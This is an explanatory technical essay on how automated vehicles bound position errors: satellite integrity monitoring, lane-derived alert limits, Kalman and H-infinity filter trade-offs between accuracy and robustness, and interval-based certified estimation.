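Small faults do little harm and large ones set off the alarm, so the worst fault in this example is of intermediate size, about 6.6 m. Even that fault causes fewer failures than the 1,900 in a million that the calculation allowed for. The bound is loose mainly because step 4 ignores the chance that the alarm catches the fault. Joerger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for a calculation fast enough to run in real time.

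The guarantee is worst-case over the size of a satellite fault but average over whether one occurs. Designers assume a fault frequency but take the worst possible size because, as *Impact of Cascading Faults on Mega Constellation Augmented GNSS PPP Integrity* (2020) explains, they know too little about the sizes of rare faults. The 10⁻⁷ bound in the example therefore holds on average over moments with and without a fault. Once a satellite has failed, the bound is much weaker, about 2 in 1,000. This is acceptable if satellites fail as rarely as the designers assume, so the fault rate matters as much as the geometry.

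To check for simultaneous faults, the receiver leaves out pairs or larger groups of satellites in the same way. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors*, describe a case from May 28 to June 2, 2002, when one wrong ionospheric correction term caused range errors of up to 16 m on several GPS satellites. With 24 satellites in view, there are 24 single faults and 276 pairs to check. Designers stop adding larger groups when the remaining combinations are improbable enough to fit within the permitted risk.

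### From lane width to an alert limit

Cars need much tighter bounds than aircraft. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues, all then at Ford, derive these bounds from road standards and a safety target. They start with the permitted failure rate. US commercial aviation had about 2.5 deaths per ten billion miles between 2010 and 2015, compared with 118 on US roads in 2016. The researchers aim for the aviation level, which they put at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile.

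They then assume that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, so the car is allowed 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. They allocate half of this to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical systems and half to the automated driver. Localization gets a tenth of the driver's share, or 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors pass on to planning and control. At speeds between 10 and 85 mph, this is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and they adopt 10⁻⁸. The one-in-a-hundred figure is the least certain part of the derivation. It comes from police-reported crashes, and they claim only that it is right to within a factor of ten for most driving.

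The dimensions of the lane and the vehicle determine the alert limit. A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the largest standard passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. On a curved ramp with a radius of 150 m, the corners of the car are closer to the lane edges, which reduces the margin to 0.72 m. A heading error also swings the ends of the car sideways. Allowing for an error of 1.5 degrees on a vehicle 5.8 m long takes up another 0.15 m, leaving 0.57 m for the sideways position error.

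Local streets have narrower lanes and sharper bends. In a 3 m lane with a 20 m bend, the margin is only 0.33 m, and even with heading error limited to 0.5 degrees, the position error must not exceed 0.29 m.

| Largest passenger vehicle | Alert limit, freeway | 95% accuracy, freeway | Alert limit, local street | 95% accuracy, local street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
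| Lengthwise | 1.40 m | 0.48 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Vertical | 1.30 m | 0.43 m | 1.40 m | 0.48 m |
| Heading | 1.50° | 0.51° | 0.50° | 0.17° |

A mid-size car has more room, with sideways limits of 0.72 m on freeways and 0.44 m on local streets. The vertical limits are set only so that the car can determine which level of a stacked interchange it is on.

Reid and colleagues leave out quiet residential streets with lanes only 2.7 m wide, because they felt that limits based on these would be too restrictive. On such a street, the largest vehicle has 0.30 m on each side when the road is straight, and about 0.25 m after the allowance for heading. A position error of 0.29 m would be within the alert limit but still put the vehicle over the edge of its lane. A carmaker that relied on these alert limits would have to exclude those streets from the operating conditions or set a tighter limit for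 them.

### The step from 95% to one in 100 million

To get from the alert limit to an accuracy that engineers can measure, Reid and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. A normal error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁸ and 1.96 standard deviations with probability 5%. For the freeway,

0.57 m / 5.73 = 0.10 m for one standard deviation, and 1.96 × 0.10 m ≈ 0.20 m.

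For local streets, dividing the 0.29 m alert limit by 5.73 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 m, which corresponds to a 95% accuracy of 0.10 m. The 95% accuracy is always the alert limit divided by 2.92.

One problem with this step is that the permitted risk is 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the calculation assumes the error takes only one value in that hour. If the error took a new, independent value every four seconds, there would be 900 chances to fail each hour. The alert limit would then have to equal about 6.8 standard deviations, and the required freeway accuracy would tighten from 0.20 m to about 0.16 m.

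The assumption of normal errors is a bigger problem, and the paper says it may not hold. Real range errors often have heavy tails, so large errors are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the sideways error still stays within 0.20 m 95% of the time but follows a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it exceeds 0.57 m about once in 800 readings instead of once in 100 million. Checking only the 95% accuracy would not reveal this difference.

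Engineers usually respond by overbounding, which means replacing the real error distribution with a simpler one, usually a wider normal distribution, that gives at least as much probability to errors beyond any given size. If the real errors are symmetric around zero with a single peak, the bound on the individual distance errors carries over to the position error, which is a weighted sum of them. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (2025) proposes a more flexible way to carry the bound over to position.

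The reliability of an overbound depends on how well engineers know the tails of the error distribution. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* explains that protection levels need error bounds that are valid down to probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. Engineers would need about 100 million independent measurements to see an event with probability 10⁻⁸ once, so their model of the far tail always rests partly on assumption.

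### What a wider error model costs

The t distribution also shows how conservative an overbound can be. Its errors usually look like those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, but a normal overbound would need a standard deviation of about 2 m to cover its tails down to a probability of 10⁻⁸. The protection level would then rise to about 11 m, roughly three lane widths, and the car could never use the position.

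Real satellite errors are milder, but they have the same effect. Yan and colleagues simulated aircraft approaches around the world with a vertical alert limit of 35 m. With GPS and Galileo together, standard ARAIM produced vertical protection levels above 60 m because the Gaussian overbound for Galileo's heavy-tailed errors was too wide. Their alternative predicts each satellite's measurement from the others and computes the alarm threshold directly from the heavy-tailed distribution. It kept the protection level below 40 m and allowed normal operation more than 92% of the time.

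Better overbounds also lower protection levels. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) reports vertical protection levels 15% lower on average for symmetric heavy-tailed errors, and 21% to 47% lower for harder cases. These reductions suggest that much of the lost availability comes from crude error models rather than the guarantee itself.

Another cost falls on ordinary accuracy. Receivers normally combine their measurements by least squares, which gives the lowest average error when the noise is normal and no satellite is faulty. But a least-squares solution may lean heavily on one satellite whose fault would be hard to notice. Joerger and colleagues therefore move the estimate part of the way towards the solution without that satellite:

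x̂ = (1 − b) x̂₀ + b x̂ⱼ,

where j is the satellite whose removal can shift the position most and b is the weight that minimizes the integrity risk. This is the same exchange that a minimax estimator makes.

In an example with six satellites and an alert limit of 15 m, least squares had an integrity risk of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, far above the permitted 10⁻⁷. The best modified estimator reduced this to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 130 times lower, but raised the standard deviation of the vertical position from 1.49 m to 2.02 m. The simple formula above did nearly as well, with a risk of 5.1 × 10⁻⁸.

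That example had a weak satellite geometry, and the loss of accuracy is usually smaller. In a worldwide simulation with GPS and Galileo and an alert limit of 10 m, the simple formula raised average availability from 92.6% to 96.7%, while the standard deviation grew by less than 4% on average. The simulation left out faults that affect a whole constellation, so the gain in practice could be different. Still, giving up a few per cent of accuracy to operate for another 4% of the time seems worthwhile.

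Low availability is itself a safety problem on the road. A pilot who loses guidance during an approach can climb away and try again, but a car that loses its position on a freeway has to rely on other sensors, hand over to a driver or stop. Stopping in a live lane endangers the passengers and the traffic behind them. Widening the bound to protect against satellite faults therefore adds some risk from lost availability, which the integrity figure does not include.

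### Reflections in city streets

Satellite faults are rare, but they are the main concern for an aircraft in open sky. In a city, blocked and reflected signals cause most of the problems. Nayak and Barth conclude that RAIM cannot be applied directly to cars, because its fault assumptions come from aviation and safety-critical driving needs more accurate positions.

Those assumptions can fail badly when several signals are faulty at once. Suppose a car receives 20 satellites and each signal has a 10% chance of being a reflection, independently of the others. More than two signals are then bad 32% of the time, and checking only single satellites and pairs would not cover those cases. To bring the uncovered share below 10⁻⁸, the receiver would have to consider up to 12 bad signals at once, or about 910,000 combinations at every update. The real problem is worse because one tall building can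 affect many signals together.

Engineers therefore try to remove the reflections before computing the bound. Julien, Bryant and colleagues, in *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity*, describe a method from u-blox, which makes satellite receivers. The receiver drops signals that change inconsistently with the others over a few seconds of driving. If too many signals look bad, it reports no position, as it would in a tunnel. For the remaining signals, it computes the bound from error distributions fitted to road measurements.

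In a road test with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per reading, the bounds along and across the road were typically a few decimetres. Over 112,405 readings, the true error exceeded the bound once, in the vertical direction. This is consistent with the target but also, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate four times as high. At one reading a second, the test's target allows a failure about every 28 hours, far more often than the target for cars, which allows one in 100 million hours.

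The test result also applies only to the readings that the receiver kept. A car among tall buildings may rarely get a bound, even if it can trust the ones it gets. The method covered the ordinary hazard of city driving but did not yet handle rare satellite failures, which engineers invented protection levels to address.

### Lidar, maps and memory

*Fault-Free Integrity of Urban Driverless Vehicle Navigation with Multi-Sensor Integration* (2024) examines how much a car needs other sensors to supplement satellite positioning. It simulates a 9 km drive along State Street in Chicago, from low-rise districts into streets lined with skyscrapers. It uses a detailed 3D map to predict which signals the buildings block or reflect, and the receiver ignores those signals. The standard deviation of the position error must be at most 0.1 m, close to what the freeway limit requires.

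With satellites alone, availability never reached 100% beyond the first 2 km, even with four constellations. An overpass interrupted the signals, and the receiver could not regain its full accuracy. Motion and wheel-speed sensors carried the position across short gaps, but their errors grew with distance. For full availability, the car needed to measure its position against a mapped landmark with lidar every 15 to 35 m, or every 1 to 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

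All of this assumes that nothing is faulty. The car must recognize each landmark correctly, but according to the study, lidar matching can fail in harsh weather, on congested streets and at roadworks. Like a satellite fault, a wrong match can shift the estimated position without warning. In principle, a car could compute its position with each landmark left out in turn, as a receiver does with satellites. The designer would then need to know how often matches fail and whether one parked lorry can cause several to fail at once.

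According to *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*, the overbounds used in ARAIM are valid only for estimators that use measurements from a single instant, not for filters that combine a car's measurements over time. An error from a reflection may last several seconds, and a filter that treats it as independent noise in each measurement will underestimate its uncertainty. Methods for persistent errors exist, but Julien and colleagues point out that these methods require the errors to behave the same way throughout the filter's memory, which is untrue for a car that turns from an open road into a narrow street.

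By 2026, the industry had accepted much of this. In *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT*, a consultancy study for the European Space Agency, Säger, Mänz and Halft (2026) consider satellite positioning insufficient on its own. They describe its close combination with motion sensors as the emerging baseline, with lidar and map matching as additional channels. They scored 24 applications that were not yet mature and found that the main technical gaps were availability, robustness and verification, rather than accuracy alone. The scores are the consultants' own judgments, but they agree with the Chicago results. Some suppliers already sell correction services that come with protection levels.

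### Testing with the worst faults

No manufacturer can verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by driving. Reid and colleagues estimate that a test fleet of reasonable size might need decades to do so. Aviation has a similar problem with ARAIM, and the draft tests that Blanch and colleagues describe avoid it by putting a fault into every trial.

The risk that a receiver's error exceeds the protection level without an alert must be at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing this directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. Nearly all the risk comes from hours with a fault, which make up at most about 1.2 in 1,000 hours, so the test can use only trials that contain a fault. The permitted rate then rises to 10⁻⁷ / (1.2 × 10⁻³), or 8.3 in 100,000 trials, and about 380,000 trials are enough. The receiver fails the test if such errors occur in more than 45 of them. A receiver that just meets the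 requirement has at most a 1% chance of failing, and one with twice the permitted risk has at most a 1% chance of passing.

The faults in these trials are close to the worst possible. When several satellites are faulty, the ratios between their errors are set to shift the position while keeping the measurements as consistent with one another as possible. All the errors then grow steadily until the position error reaches 1.5 times the protection level. As in the example with five satellites, the most dangerous fault size is intermediate and depends on the receiver's design, but a steadily growing fault passes through it whatever the design.

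The tests draw the ordinary noise from a normal distribution and take the fault rates as given, so they can show that a receiver computes its bound correctly but not that the error model is right. For cars, getting the error model right is harder than computing the bound. *Fault-Free Integrity of Urban Driverless Vehicle Navigation with Multi-Sensor Integration* noted in 2024 that self-driving vehicles had no official numerical integrity requirements. A comparable road test would need such requirements and agreed rates for reflections, mismatched landmarks and outdated maps, but these rates differ from one street to the next.

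## State filtering from camera measurements: a proof that accuracy costs robustness

An automated car's camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead many times a second, each time with a small error. The Kalman filter, which dates from the early 1960s, is the usual way to combine these measurements. It has the lowest mean squared error of any filter if the motion is linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the designer knows how large the noise is. Like a satellite protection level, the filter depends on an error model, and a camera's errors change with the weather.

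*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proved that this dependence is partly unavoidable. Among filters with a fixed gain, those with the lowest error under the expected noise are the most sensitive to a change in that noise. A filter that detects the change can avoid much of this sensitivity, but it can also misclassify a car's braking as noise from bad weather.

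### Prediction, correction and the gain

The Kalman filter repeats two steps. It first predicts the new distance from the last estimate and a model of how the distance changes. When the next measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + L · (measurement − prediction).

The fraction L is the gain. With a gain of 0 the filter does not use the camera measurement, and with a gain of 1 it outputs the raw measurement.

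Suppose the prediction has error variance M, the measurement has error variance R, and the two errors are independent. With gain L, the new estimate has error variance (1 − L)²M + L²R. This is smallest at L = M/(M + R), so the best gain falls as sensor noise rises. The designer has to supply R, usually from errors in recorded drives. If the true variance is larger than the supplied R, the gain is too high and the filter reports less uncertainty than it should. According to *A Review of Nonlinear Filtering Algorithms in Integrated Navigation Systems*, inaccurate noise statistics can degrade the estimate or even make it diverge.

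When a filter estimates several quantities, such as position and speed, the gain becomes a matrix. Vehicle motion is also nonlinear, so engineers often use an extended Kalman filter. As *Review of State Estimation Methods for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* explains, this filter replaces the nonlinear model with a linear approximation at each time step and then proceeds as before.

### A filter designed for clear weather

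Suppose the distance to the car ahead follows a random walk, changing between frames by a random step with mean zero and variance 1 m². This is a crude model of traffic, but engineers use random walks for quantities that drift. For example, *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (2026) models the stiffness of a car's tyres this way so the filter can keep adjusting its estimate.

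With a constant gain, the error after each correction is

new error = (1 − L) · (old error + step) − L · sensor noise.

After many frames its variance settles at a value P that satisfies P = (1 − L)²(P + 1) + L²R. Solving for P gives

P = [(1 − L)² + L²R] / [1 − (1 − L)²].

Suppose R is 1 m² in clear weather, so the best gain is 0.618. If heavy rain triples the camera's typical error, R rises to 9 m².

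| Gain L | Error variance in clear weather (m²) | Error variance in heavy rain (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best in clear weather) | 0.62 | 4.20 |
| 0.52 | 0.65 | 3.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| 0.28 (best in heavy rain) | 1.23 | 2.54 |

A gain of 0.4 makes the error about a third higher in clear weather and a third lower in the rain. It is the better choice when R exceeds about 2 m².

For any fixed gain, P rises linearly with R, so the average risk over different kinds of weather depends only on the average R. If it rains heavily for a tenth of the driving time, the average R is 1.8 m² and the gain with the lowest average risk is 0.52. If R can be anywhere from 1 to 9 m², each gain does worst at 9, so the minimax gain is the best gain for R = 9 m², which is 0.28. Rotea and Lana prove a general version of this in *State Estimation with Probability Constraints*. They show that when the designer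 knows only that the noise covariances lie in certain sets, an ordinary Kalman filter designed for the worst combination in those sets is a minimax filter.

Such a filter is no harder to run than any other Kalman filter, but it can be needlessly pessimistic if the sets are too wide. In Rotea and Lana's example, a radar tracks an aircraft that will probably stay within a band around its planned route. Leaving this knowledge out of the design raised the worst-case error by more than 20%. The designer of a car's filter could similarly use the lane.

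### What the theorem proves

Al Makdah and colleagues consider a vehicle whose state x, such as its position and velocity, evolves as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t), with measurements y(t) = C x(t) + v(t).

Here w is a random disturbance and v is measurement noise. A learned map turns a camera image into the position measurement y. The proof assumes that training has produced an accurate map but a wrong estimate of the noise covariance R, because the training data were limited, the weather has changed or someone has tampered with the sensor. The filter has a constant gain L, and P(L) is its long-run error variance, summed over all the quantities it estimates.

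Their measure of sensitivity, S(L), is the rate at which P(L) rises as the measurement noise increases, and they show how to compute it from the gain. S(L) equals the error variance the filter would have if the vehicle moved exactly as the model predicts and each measurement had noise of variance 1, so it measures how much sensor noise gets through the filter. In the example, S = L/(2 − L), which is 0.45 for the gain 0.618 and 0.25 for the gain 0.4. Multiplying these by the 8 m² increase in R gives the increases in the table, 3.58 and 2.00 m².

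Suppose the error variance under the expected noise may be at most δ, and let S*(δ) be the lowest sensitivity that any gain can achieve within that limit. By the theorem, if the motion model is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away, S*(δ) strictly decreases as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error variance to that of a filter with zero gain. If a filter already has the lowest sensitivity possible for its error variance, lowering its sensitivity further always raises its error under the expected noise.

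To prove this, Al Makdah and colleagues minimize S(L) + λP(L), where λ is the weight on accuracy. They show that this sum has exactly one minimum for each positive λ. At that minimum, any small change in the gain L that reduces S must increase P, because otherwise the sum could fall further. They also show that P falls steadily as λ grows, so each accepted error corresponds to one value of λ and one gain.

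Because P is linear in R, the gain that minimizes S + λP also minimizes the error variance for a sensor with extra noise of variance 1/λ. Every filter on the curve is therefore a Kalman filter for a camera noisier than the one in the training data. The gain 0.4 in the example is optimal for R = 3.75 m². If the noise variance can rise by at most Δ, the worst-case error is P + Δ·S, and setting λ to 1/Δ minimizes it. This formula is exact for a single measured quantity and an upper bound for several. With Δ = 8 m², the resulting gain is again 0.28.

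Setting the gain slightly below the Kalman gain reduces the sensitivity and barely raises the error, because the error is smallest at the Kalman gain and changes slowly near it. In the example, reducing the gain from 0.618 to 0.55 raises the clear-weather error by 2.5% and cuts the sensitivity by 15%. A designer who doubts the noise estimate even slightly should probably choose a gain below the nominal optimum.

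The filter at the far end of the curve has zero gain and zero sensitivity because it ignores the camera, so minimizing S alone is not a useful goal. A car's position does not return to a fixed value after a disturbance, and without measurements the position error would grow without limit. The proof does not cover models with this property. Al Makdah and colleagues extend the argument to most unstable systems but leave those on the border of stability, including the random walk, to future research. Still, the formula for P shows directly that the conflict exists in the random-walk example.

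### Rain in a simulator, and the controller behind the filter

The proof assumes normally distributed noise, but camera errors often don't follow a normal distribution. Al Makdah and colleagues therefore took position errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear weather and in rain. They designed six filters, each to accept a different level of error, and ran them all with both sets of errors. The filter with the lowest error in clear weather had the largest relative increase in error in the rain, and the filter with the highest error in clear weather had the smallest.

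The trade-off thus seems to hold even when the noise isn't normal, but the measure of sensitivity exaggerates it, because it divides each filter's increase in error by its clear-weather error. Even if rain had added the same amount of error to all six filters, the most accurate one would have come out as the most sensitive.

They also simulated a vehicle that follows a set path using only position measurements. The vehicle stayed closer to the path with the Kalman filter when the measurement noise had the expected variance of 0.1, and closer with a more robust filter when the variance was 2.5. The robust filter is equivalent to a Kalman filter designed for a variance of about 3.4, so it happened to suit the higher noise in this test. A filter designed for much more or much less noise would have helped less.

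In a numerical test on one system, changing the controller did not make up for a sensitive filter. The paper varies the gains of both the filter and the controller to find the lowest sensitivity at each level of driving performance. Optimizing both gains, only the filter's, or only the controller's gave the same trade-off curve. The paper does not prove that this holds in general.

Other work proves limits on driving error but assumes the noise is known. Yan and colleagues derive an upper bound on their cruise controller's mean squared deviation from the desired motion.

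### How much accuracy a robust filter gives up

Two criteria with different best gains will always conflict somewhere, so the existence of a trade-off is little evidence that it matters in practice. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) set out to bound the size of the trade-off, noting that Al Makdah and colleagues prove that it exists but do not analyse how severe it is.

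They also use a stronger kind of disturbance. Al Makdah and colleagues change the variance of the noise and average over everything that noise might do. Zhang and colleagues let an adversary see the noise and then add the most harmful error to the measurements. The adversary's only limit is a total size ε, the square root of the summed squares of the added errors. When the filter estimates a single quantity and its error is already e, the largest squared error the adversary can cause is

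(|e| + ε‖L‖)²,

where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared weights that the filter gives to all past measurements. In the random-walk example this sum equals S, so the same filters are vulnerable to both kinds of disturbance. With ε = 3 m, the mean squared error rises from 0.62 to 7.2 m² for the gain 0.618, and from 0.81 to 5.2 m² for the gain 0.4.

The severity of this tradeoff depends mainly on observability, which is how strongly the unknown state affects the measurements. If two different states produce nearly the same measurements, a filter needs large weights to tell them apart, and these weights amplify any error in the data. When Zhang and colleagues gradually reduced observability in simulations, both the ordinary and the adversarial error rose, and the gap between the most accurate and the most robust filter widened.

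Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, found the same dependence for filters that run indefinitely. When a controller acts on the filter's output, poor observability and poor control over the system worsen each other's effects.

This suggests that the choice of sensors for a car can matter as much as the choice of gain. If a camera measures only position, the estimator has to infer speed from small differences between frames, so making the speed estimate robust means giving up a lot of accuracy. A radar that measures relative speed directly should reduce that loss.

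Zhang and colleagues also replaced the linear filter with a small neural network with two layers of ten neurons, and got roughly the same trade-off. They had expected this because linear filters are already optimal at both extremes for the linear system they simulated. The test therefore provides little evidence about systems whose noise changes from day to day.

### The H-infinity filter and a car that brakes

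The H-infinity filter takes a different approach to uncertain noise. Its designer does not model the disturbances as random at all. *A Novel Comprehensive Scheme for Vehicle State Estimation* (2021) writes its criterion as a ratio between the energy of the errors and the energy of the disturbances, where energy means a weighted sum of squares over time:

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / [ ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + Σ(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²) ] < γ².

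The filter keeps this ratio below γ² for every sequence of disturbances w and v and every initial error x₀ − x̂₀. A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee, but below a certain value of γ, no filter can meet the guarantee.

*A Review of Nonlinear Filtering Algorithms in Integrated Navigation Systems* describes the H-infinity filter as needing no noise statistics, but the designer still has to choose the weights on w and v, which affect the gain much as the assumed variances do in a Kalman filter. The guarantee limits only the ratio of estimation error to disturbance. If the disturbances double, the permitted error doubles too, so the error has no limit in metres unless the designer also assumes a limit on the disturbances, as in bounded-error filters.

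In the random-walk example with equal weights and a long drive, the largest possible ratio is 1 + [(1 − L)/L]². It is 3.25 for a gain of 0.4, 1.38 for a gain of 0.618, and 1 for a gain of 1, which uses the raw measurement. The best H-infinity filter therefore has a gain of 1, while the filters that are robust to rain have gains below 0.618. *A Novel Comprehensive Scheme for Vehicle State Estimation* also notes that the H-infinity criterion gives more weight to the measurements.

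The most harmful disturbance here is a steady one. Suppose the car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s and the camera delivers ten frames a second, so the distance shrinks by 2 m per frame. The random-walk model predicts no change, so with gain L the estimate lags by (1 − L)/L times the change per frame. The car overestimates the distance by 3 m on average with a gain of 0.4, and by 1.2 m with a gain of 0.618. A gain of 1 removes the lag, but the error variance from noise is then 1 m² in clear weather and 9 m² in the rain.

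Making a filter "robust" can thus mean lowering its gain, to protect against a noisier camera, or raising it, to protect against movement that the model does not predict. Even the ordinary Kalman filter is minimax in one sense. For a given disturbance energy, it has the smallest worst-case error when the error is measured at one chosen moment rather than summed over the whole drive. *Minimax Performance Limits for Multiple-Model Estimation* (Kjellqvist, 2024) cites this result from earlier work.

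### Kalman and H-infinity filters in vehicle studies

Direct comparisons in vehicles mostly favour the H-infinity filter. *A Novel Comprehensive Scheme for Vehicle State Estimation* uses one extended H-infinity filter to estimate the car's mass and another to estimate its speed, yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it moves). In simulated double lane changes, both this scheme and an extended Kalman filter started with a mass estimate of 1,000 kg, while the true mass was 1,420 kg.

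On a dry road, the H-infinity filter's mass estimate settled at 1,400 kg after about 8 seconds, and the Kalman filter's settled at 1,250 kg after about 12. The H-infinity filter also had lower errors for speed, yaw rate and sideslip. On a slippery road, the mass estimates ended at 1,422 and 1,350 kg, respectively.

Satria and Best (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparison between Kalman filter and Robust filter for vehicle handling dynamics*, using filters that relied only on accelerometers. They tested a Kalman filter and a robust filter, both based on a linear vehicle model, against a more detailed simulation in which the tyres lose grip, and judged that the robust filter had more potential.

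In both studies, the simulated car differed from the filter's model, so the conditions under which the Kalman filter is optimal never held. The comparisons therefore show that the H-infinity filter helps when the model is wrong, but not how much worse it performs than the Kalman filter when the model is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested that case on a simple linear system. The Kalman filter was the most accurate with normal noise. When they added a slow oscillation to the sensor readings to imitate drift, their own adversarially robust filter did much better than both the Kalman and H-infinity filters. They judged the H-infinity filter overly conservative in both tests. The H-infinity filter probably makes most sense for quantities such as sideslip, where the tyre model is often wrong and cars rarely have sensors that measure them directly.

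### Filters that recognize the change

The theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues applies to filters with a single constant gain. A filter that detects whether it is raining could use a gain of 0.618 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, and have the lowest error in both.

Broadly, the interacting multiple-model filter runs several Kalman filters in parallel and continually updates the probability of each model. The positioning system in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Model-Assisted Global Positioning Method for Autonomous Vehicles* combines two extended Kalman filters. One uses a kinematic model of the car, which describes only its motion, and the other uses a dynamic model, which includes the forces. The filters' weights shift as driving conditions change. The method is practical but has no worst-case guarantee.

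Kjellqvist provides a worst-case guarantee for a simpler problem, in which the true model is unknown but fixed and belongs to a finite list. The guarantee bounds the ratio of the squared error at a given time to the disturbance energy, without assuming any noise statistics. The size of the bound depends on whether the measurements can distinguish the models.

In one example, the sensor reports either the state or its negative, with no indication of which, so every measurement fits two opposite states. If the state also tends to grow by 10% per step, the best possible worst-case error grows exponentially. In another example, two stable models produce clearly different measurements, and the worst-case error is close to that of a filter given the true model. Protecting against several models can therefore add little to the worst-case error, but Kjellqvist notes that the result is conservative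 when good noise statistics are available. Extending the result to models that switch during a drive, as when the weather changes, is hard because the number of possible model sequences grows exponentially.

Kunisch and Schröder (2025), in *Risk Averse Deterministic Kalman Filters for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, offer a way to choose how cautious the combination should be. They run one Kalman filter for each possible model. For each model k and each candidate state x, they compute an energy Vₖ(x), the smallest total disturbance that would explain the measurements if the vehicle were now in state x. They then choose the x that minimizes

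(1/a) · ln( average of exp(a·Vₖ(x)) over all models k ),

where a is the degree of risk aversion. As a approaches zero this becomes the average energy, and as a grows it becomes the largest energy of any model. They prove bounds on how far the estimate can be from that of a filter that knows the true model. The bounds depend on how widely the possible models vary.

This kind of caution does not always help. A model that fits the measurements badly needs a lot of energy to explain them, so it can dominate the worst case. Suppose one filter assumes clear-weather noise and the other assumes rain noise. The clear-weather filter weights squared sensor error nine times as heavily and needs more energy in any weather. The worst-case estimate would soon follow the clear-weather filter even in heavy rain, when that filter's gain is too high. Kjellqvist's estimator instead gives less weight to models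 that have fitted badly, which seems better when the models can be distinguished from the measurements.

An adaptive filter keeps a single model and adjusts its assumed noise as the car drives. *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation Across Vehicles* (2026) describes filters that raise the assumed measurement noise when the tyres slip heavily. *An Adaptive Unscented Kalman Filter for the Estimation of the Vehicle Velocity* compares such a filter with a well-tuned one whose noise settings stay fixed. In real tests on a road with good grip, both filters performed well and the adaptive one was only marginally better. In simulated extreme manoeuvres on slippery or changing surfaces, the adaptive filter was clearly better.

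This is the best evidence here that adaptation can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the adaptive filter gained robustness with no apparent loss of accuracy in ordinary driving. However, the results for difficult conditions come only from simulation. Other studies found larger gains, but perhaps only because they used weaker filters for comparison. In *Research on a Real-Time Estimation Method of Vehicle Sideslip Angle*, a plain Kalman filter had 2.6 to 5.5 times the error of an adaptive extended Kalman filter, but the two differed in more than their ability to adapt.

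In the random-walk example, a filter could adapt to heavy rain by tracking the squared difference between measurement and prediction. With the gain 0.618, this averages 2.6 m² in clear weather and 14.2 m² in heavy rain. In clear weather, the average over 20 frames would exceed 5 m² less than 1% of the time, so the filter could detect the rain within about two seconds and lower its gain. Until then, it would have the larger error of a filter designed for clear weather.

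But when the car approaches the stationary queue at 20 m/s in clear weather, the average squared difference is 13.1 m², almost the same as in the rain. A filter that treats this as sensor noise will lower its gain to 0.28, and its overestimate of the distance will grow from 1.2 to 5.1 m. The filter could distinguish the two cases by the sign of the differences, because noise produces both signs and the car's approach produces mostly one. A real filter would also estimate speed, which removes the lag at constant speed, but it could still treat the effect of sudden braking as sensor noise.

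## Certified perception: bounds for every input in a stated set

A set-membership estimator returns a set of values that is certain to contain the true one as long as every sensor error stays within a stated limit. It needs only that limit, whereas a Kalman filter returns a single best estimate whose accuracy depends on how large the errors usually are. Researchers have begun to obtain guarantees like those of set-membership estimators for estimates from camera images, by computing with every image in a stated set at once. So far these sets of images are small, and an image with fog or an unfamiliar object can easily fall outside them.

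### Adding and intersecting intervals

Suppose a car is between 10 and 12 m past a marker on the road. It moves forward by 1 m, give or take 0.2 m, so it must now be between 10.8 and 13.2 m past the marker. The camera then measures 12.5 m with an error of at most 0.5 m. The car must be in both intervals, so the estimator keeps their intersection:

[10.8, 13.2] ∩ [12.0, 13.0] = [12.0, 13.0].

The camera's interval lies inside the predicted one, so the prediction does not narrow it. If the camera had measured 13.0 m, its interval would have been [12.5, 13.5], and the prediction would have cut this to [12.5, 13.2]. When the car approaches a stop line, the planner has to brake as if the car were at the far end of the interval. A wide interval is therefore safe but makes the car brake early.

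If the intersection is empty, at least one assumption was false. For example, a reading of 14.5 m would give the interval [14.0, 15.0], which does not overlap the predicted interval. Either the camera's error exceeded 0.5 m, the car moved more than 1.2 m, or the starting interval was wrong. The estimator cannot identify which, but it can raise an alarm, whereas a basic Kalman filter would return a value between the prediction and the reading.

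The intersection can be non-empty even when a measurement error exceeds its limit. Suppose the car is at 12.9 m and the camera measures 12.2 m, an error of 0.7 m. The intersection is [11.7, 12.7], which looks normal but excludes the true position.

Repeated measurements also help less reliably than one might expect. If the car stands still and the camera takes many readings, the width of the intersection in metres is

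1 − (largest error − smallest error),

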